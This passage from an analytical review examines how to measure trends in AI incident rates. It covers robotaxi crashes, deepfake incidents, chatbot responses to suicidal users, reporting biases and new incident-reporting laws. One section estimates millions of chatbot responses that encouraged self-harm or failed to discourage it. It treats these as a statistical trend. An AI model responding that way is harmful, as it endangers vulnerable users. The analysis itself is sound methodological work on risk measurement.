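Mengesha and colleagues avoid the geographical mismatch by using national data for both the numerator and the denominator of the rate. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems.

| Events | Number | Million miles | Events per million miles |
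|---|---|---|---|
| AIID incidents, December 2020–November 2024 | 39 | 23.4 | 1.67 |
| California collision reports, same period | about 510 | 23.4 | about 22 |
| US crash reports, 2024 | 537 | about 57 | 9.4 |
| US crash reports, 2025 | 1,021 | about 187 | 5.5 |

The figure of 510 is an estimate that assumes the DMV's 793 reports were spread evenly over the 74 months from January 2019 to February 2025. It gives a rate about 13 times AIID's for the same miles. Abraham and colleagues call AIID's rate of 1.67 per million miles comparable to the human drivers' rate of roughly 2.1 police-reported crashes, though they urge caution. The DMV's reports would make autonomous vehicles look ten times as dangerous as human drivers. Neither comparison is fair, because each source has its own rules for which events to include.

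The national rate fell by 42% in a year. The weakest part of this estimate is the mileage for 2025, which is based on announcements by the robotaxi company Waymo. Mengesha and colleagues estimate the industry's miles from Waymo's by averaging two figures for Waymo's share, 49% of miles and 68% of crash reports. Treating the second figure as a share of miles assumes that Waymo crashes as often per mile as its competitors do. But the rate for 2025 would be 4.4 with the first figure alone and 7.5 with the second, both below the 9.4 for 2024. The decline is therefore fairly certain, though it could partly come from safer companies doing more of the driving.

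### Expert judgment

Abraham and colleagues conclude that no statistical method applied to AIID alone can establish how risk is changing, and that experts should decide, using the statistics as one input. In a conference abstract, they say their framework is meant for "structuring expert judgment, not replacing it".

To show how this might work, they set aside the DMV data and read the AIID reports, excluding Tesla incidents and focusing on California. They assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that incidents depend mostly on miles driven. They identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016; Cruise's arrival, marked by a crash in June 2022; and Cruise's exit after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023.

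The last date is two months after one of the breaks that a statistical test found in the DMV data, and the June 2022 date is six months after another. This is a modest success, but the readers had already seen the DMV data, so a panel that had not would provide a better test.

Experts can correct errors that a formula would miss, such as counting supervised cars as autonomous. But if they assume that cars don't become more dangerous, they can't detect an increase in danger. The study acknowledges that this reasoning finds "transitions in deployment regime rather than transitions in underlying risk".

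### Deepfakes and GitHub stars

Deepfakes have no equivalent of miles driven for calculating an incident rate. Santoro suggests several possible denominators, including the number of synthetic files, the number of people who see them and the number of situations in which a deepfake could do harm, but nobody records any of these.

As a substitute, Abraham and colleagues used stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users star a project to bookmark it or show approval. The researchers built an index by adding up the stars of eight deepfake projects, halving each star's weight for every 24 months of age. They then modelled monthly incidents using this index, Google searches for "deepfake" and a curve over time. They used the term "excess risk" for whatever the model did not explain.

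Excess risk rose in March 2022 and averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its long-run mean for the remaining 43 months. The researchers call this an irreversible move to a persistent harm. Raw counts did not surge until 2023, so the adjustment appeared to reveal the change a year earlier.

However, stars measure programmers' interest in a tool rather than how much people use it. One person can make thousands of deepfakes with a tool they never starred, and commercial apps may have no public code. The researchers also scaled the index to run from 10 to 100, so measured exposure could grow at most tenfold. Average monthly incidents grew 66-fold, from 0.2 in the earliest years to 13.2 in 2025. Incidents per unit of this index would therefore have risen more than sixfold regardless of how many deepfakes people made.

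Excess risk does not measure the rate of harm per deepfake either. The model's time curve fits any smooth rise or fall in that rate, so excess risk measures only departures from the curve.

Excess risk varied within the 43-month plateau. When the researchers divided the data more finely, it was 0.69 standard deviations above the mean from January 2023 to January 2025 but only 0.05 above it from February to September 2025, when incidents were most frequent. They leave open whether risk returned to normal or the index grew faster than the incidents. The timing of the main break is also uncertain. It moved to February 2022 when they repeated the analysis with different half-lives for the stars, and to September 2021 when they reran it with the original 24-month half-life.

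The labels also depend on the method. The main analysis labels the last eight months "endemic unmitigated", meaning persistent and uncontrolled. With finer divisions and the six phases used for vehicles, the same months are labeled "rare mitigated". The study is reasonable evidence that reports of deepfake incidents rose to a higher level in the early 2020s, but it can't show whether the average deepfake became more harmful.

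### Harmful chatbot responses

Mengesha and colleagues also estimated how many conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm had a harmful response. They count a response as harmful if the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. They had no direct measurements, so they combined several sources:

1. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users, divided by ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic to cover other providers, and took 18% of the total as American. This gave 34 million weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
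2. They applied OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users with signs of suicidal planning or intent, and added up the weeks. This gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. They multiplied these by the share of responses that OpenAI had rated undesirable in its own tests.

The test share was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The table splits 2025 into these periods, on the assumption that the number of users grew by the same amount each month.

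| Period | Relevant conversations (millions) | Harmful share in tests | Harmful responses (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4 | 60% | 2.4 |
| January–July 2025 | 5.3 | 60% | 3.2 |
| August–September 2025 | 2.4 | 20% | 0.5 |
| October–December 2025 | 4.3 | 8% | 0.3 |
| All of 2025 | 12 | 33% | 4.0 |

The number of harmful responses rose by two thirds, while harm per conversation fell from 60% to 33%. Mengesha and colleagues classify this trend as "mitigating", their term for a rate of harm that falls as exposure grows.

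Annual totals don't show how the number of harmful responses changed within 2025. The same assumptions give about 130,000 harmful responses in January 2024, 640,000 in July 2025 and 130,000 again in December 2025, although seven times as many people were using chatbots by then. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a year.

The decline in harm per conversation comes entirely from OpenAI's tests. User numbers cancel out because they affect the numerator and denominator equally, and the calculation uses no data on how chatbots responded to real users. The tests used what OpenAI calls "challenging" conversations, which are probably harder than most real ones, so 60% is likely too high for ordinary use. OpenAI also published no results for models before GPT-4o, so part of the 2024 figure is an assumption.

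Applying the results to other companies affects the trend more. If other providers handled 37% of conversations late in 2025 and their harmful share was still 60%, harm per conversation in 2025 would be 43% instead of 33%, and there would be 5.2 million harmful responses. The average is also weak evidence about teenagers, who feature in most of the best-known suicide cases, and about the character chatbots popular with them.

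To express uncertainty, the researchers treat each harm estimate as accurate to within a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate to within a factor of 1.5. Simulation then gives a probability for each classification:

- mitigating: 58.6%
- unclassifiable: 31.6%
- escalating, with harm per conversation and exposure both rising: 9.8%

These probabilities should carry little weight. The simulation varies harm and exposure independently, but the harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by the test share. An error in user numbers would therefore change both by the same proportion and leave harm per conversation the same. The main uncertainty is whether the tests reflect actual conversations, and the factors of 2 and 1.5 are only rough guesses about that.

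### When biases cancel

Mengesha and colleagues defend using imperfect data by arguing that stable biases cancel when an analyst compares two periods with the same method. For example, a database that always misses nine in ten harms undercounts them but still gives the correct growth rate.

Let p be the share of harms that the data capture and q the share of exposure, with 1 and 2 marking the two periods. Then

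recorded change in rate = true change × (p₂/p₁)/(q₂/q₁)

The biases cancel if p and q both stay the same or change by the same proportion. Duplicate reports in NHTSA's data may meet this condition. Several companies may report the same crash, but duplicates don't affect the trend if they make up a similar share of reports each year. User numbers in the chatbot study cancel because the same estimate is in both the numerator and the denominator of the rate.

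For news-based databases, p is unlikely to stay the same. As an invented example, suppose the chance that an incident is ever reported falls from 10% to 8% between two years, and the database has 95% of the reports it will eventually get for the older year but only 80% for the newer one. The recorded rate falls by about a third even if the true rate has not changed. Comparing both years' totals at the same age, such as by using first published totals, corrects for the reports still to come if reporting delays stay the same, but it doesn't correct for the fall in the chance of being reported.

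Growth in launches is a problem when its rate changes. If launches grow at a constant exponential rate, the mix of old and new systems stays the same, and so does the bias from having many young systems. If growth then levels off, failures per launch rise even though no product has become less reliable, as in the earlier two-type example. An analyst who assumed that the bias cancels out would mistake this rise for a decline in safety.

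Changes in duration distort trends in prevalence. If episodes shortened from ten weeks to four, the share of people affected in a given week would fall by 55% even if the number of new episodes stayed the same. Shorter system lifetimes have the same effect on a count of running systems.

So the argument holds when reporting habits, follow-up time, growth rates and durations all stay roughly the same. That is plausible for a mature industry over a short period, but doubtful for chatbots between 2024 and 2025, when the number of users, the models and public attention changed quickly.

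### Under-reporting as AI becomes routine

Abraham and colleagues warn that rising incident counts can make AI seem more hazardous when it is only more common. But AI can also seem to be getting safer when people only report its errors less often. A chatbot's false answer was news in 2023, but journalists may ignore the same error once such errors are familiar, and incidents per use would then appear to fall.

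Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) raise this concern about their own results in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insurance for AI agents. They built an index of incidents from AIID entries, lawsuits and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, such as the number of banned accounts. They compared it with an index of use based on user numbers, messages, the volume of text processed and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew almost fourfold and use about nineteenfold, so the ratio of incidents to use fell by over 80%. It still fell by more than two thirds with any one data source removed.

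They say media attention could inflate AIID's count, while growing under-reporting could shrink it, and they suspect under-reporting "heavily dominates". If so, some of the 80% fall is not real. Leaving out data sources one at a time can't settle this, because AIID and the lawsuits could both lose coverage as AI becomes familiar.

Their one comparison within a single company shows much less improvement. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while daily messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12%. These counts don't depend on journalists, but they do depend on how hard OpenAI looks for violations, and they include harms that it prevented. If OpenAI looked harder in 2025, the real improvement could be larger.

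### Bounds where correction is impossible

Even if nobody knows how reporting has changed, an analyst can calculate how large a change would overturn the result. The table shows how far the share of harms captured would have to fall to fully explain each decline, assuming the exposure data are right. For OpenAI's moderation data, that share is the proportion of violations OpenAI detects or acts on.

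| Measure | Rate at the end as a share of the rate at the start | Fall in the share captured that would explain it |
|---|---|---|
| AIID incidents per dollar of business spending, 2023–2025 | 8.7% | 11-fold |
| Lawsuits per dollar of business spending, 2023–2025 | 12.1% | 8-fold |
| Combined incident index per unit of use, 2023–2025 | 19.6% | 5-fold |
| US autonomous vehicle crashes per mile, 2024–2025 | 58% | 1.7-fold |
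| OpenAI moderation actions per message, 2024–2025 | 87.5% | 1.1-fold |

The vehicle result is probably stronger evidence of a real improvement than the combined index, despite the smaller fall. Companies are legally required to report crashes, so a 1.7-fold fall in crash reporting is harder to believe than a fivefold fall in news coverage per incident. The first two rows use spending to measure exposure, but a dollar may buy a different amount of use each year.

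*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) proposes bounds based on the work of the economist Charles Manski. These give a range of possible values instead of a single corrected estimate, and the range widens as the share of unreported incidents grows. The paper doesn't calculate any bounds for AI incidents, but a simple version is easy to construct.

As an invented example, suppose an analyst is confident only that between 5% and 20% of incidents were reported in each year. Then 40 recorded incidents could mean there were between 200 and 800 in total. The chance of a report could have quadrupled or dropped to a quarter between the years, so if the recorded rate fell to 19.6% of its old level, the real rate could have fallen to anywhere between 5% and 78%. The analyst would still know that it fell. If the lower limit is 2% instead of 5%, the range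 is from 2% to 196%, and the analyst can't tell whether the rate fell or nearly doubled.

Recorded cases give only a lower bound on the number of harms. For harmful chatbot responses in 2025, AIID contains six individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. The estimated 12 million relevant conversations are an upper bound. This range is too wide to support any claim about a trend, and narrowing it requires either better data or an assumption about reporting.

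Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. They declined to classify wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition. There are only a few documented cases a year. Seven federal agencies alone had run about 60,000 searches by April 2023, and nobody has an inventory of searches by state and local police.

They also declined to classify deepfake investment scams. US residents filed about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud with the FBI in 2025, and about 4,400 of these mentioned AI. Older surveys suggest that fewer than 5% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau (a consumer organisation), so the number of victims could be 20 times the number of complaints. The number of attempted scams is unknown. The researchers thought attempts were probably growing faster than losses, but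 they did not treat this as a finding.

### What reporting laws will add

California's vehicle rules work well for research because they cover minor collisions, require mileage data and produce records that outsiders can use. The newer AI laws are narrower, according to Mengesha and colleagues' summary.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | providers and deployers | serious incidents | postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
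| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | providers | serious incidents | already in force |
| California's SB 53 | a few frontier developers | catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control | already in force |
| New York's RAISE Act | a few frontier developers | similar events | January 2027 |

The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) reports that an amendment moved the EU duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Until then, the EU will get few mandatory reports about systems such as hiring tools and credit scoring, where slow harms are most likely to go unreported in the news.

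These laws should improve data on when incidents happened, since a report to a regulator can hardly omit the date. Correcting for growth also requires the date the operator launched that version of the system. Measuring duration requires an end date, which may not exist when a company files its first report.

The larger gap is in exposure data, because these duties cover incidents but not the number of conversations, decisions or systems in use. The EU Act separately requires some providers to monitor their products after release, but neither the Act nor its code of practice for general-purpose models specifies how to analyse the data. A regulator could ask companies for usage figures, but outsiders would still lack the denominators needed to turn incident counts into rates.

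Outsiders may not get the counts either. Different EU bodies will receive reports about different kinds of AI, and none has a mandate to combine or publish them. The two state laws don't require reports to be made public. They also cover events so rare that even complete data would contain too few cases to show a trend.

The start of a reporting duty will also make earlier and later incident counts impossible to compare directly. If the share of serious incidents reported to a regulator rises from 10% to 60% (both figures are invented), its count will rise sixfold even if the number of incidents doesn't change. Analysts will need to start a new series when the duty begins, and they won't be able to compare two full years under the high-risk rules before the end of 2029.
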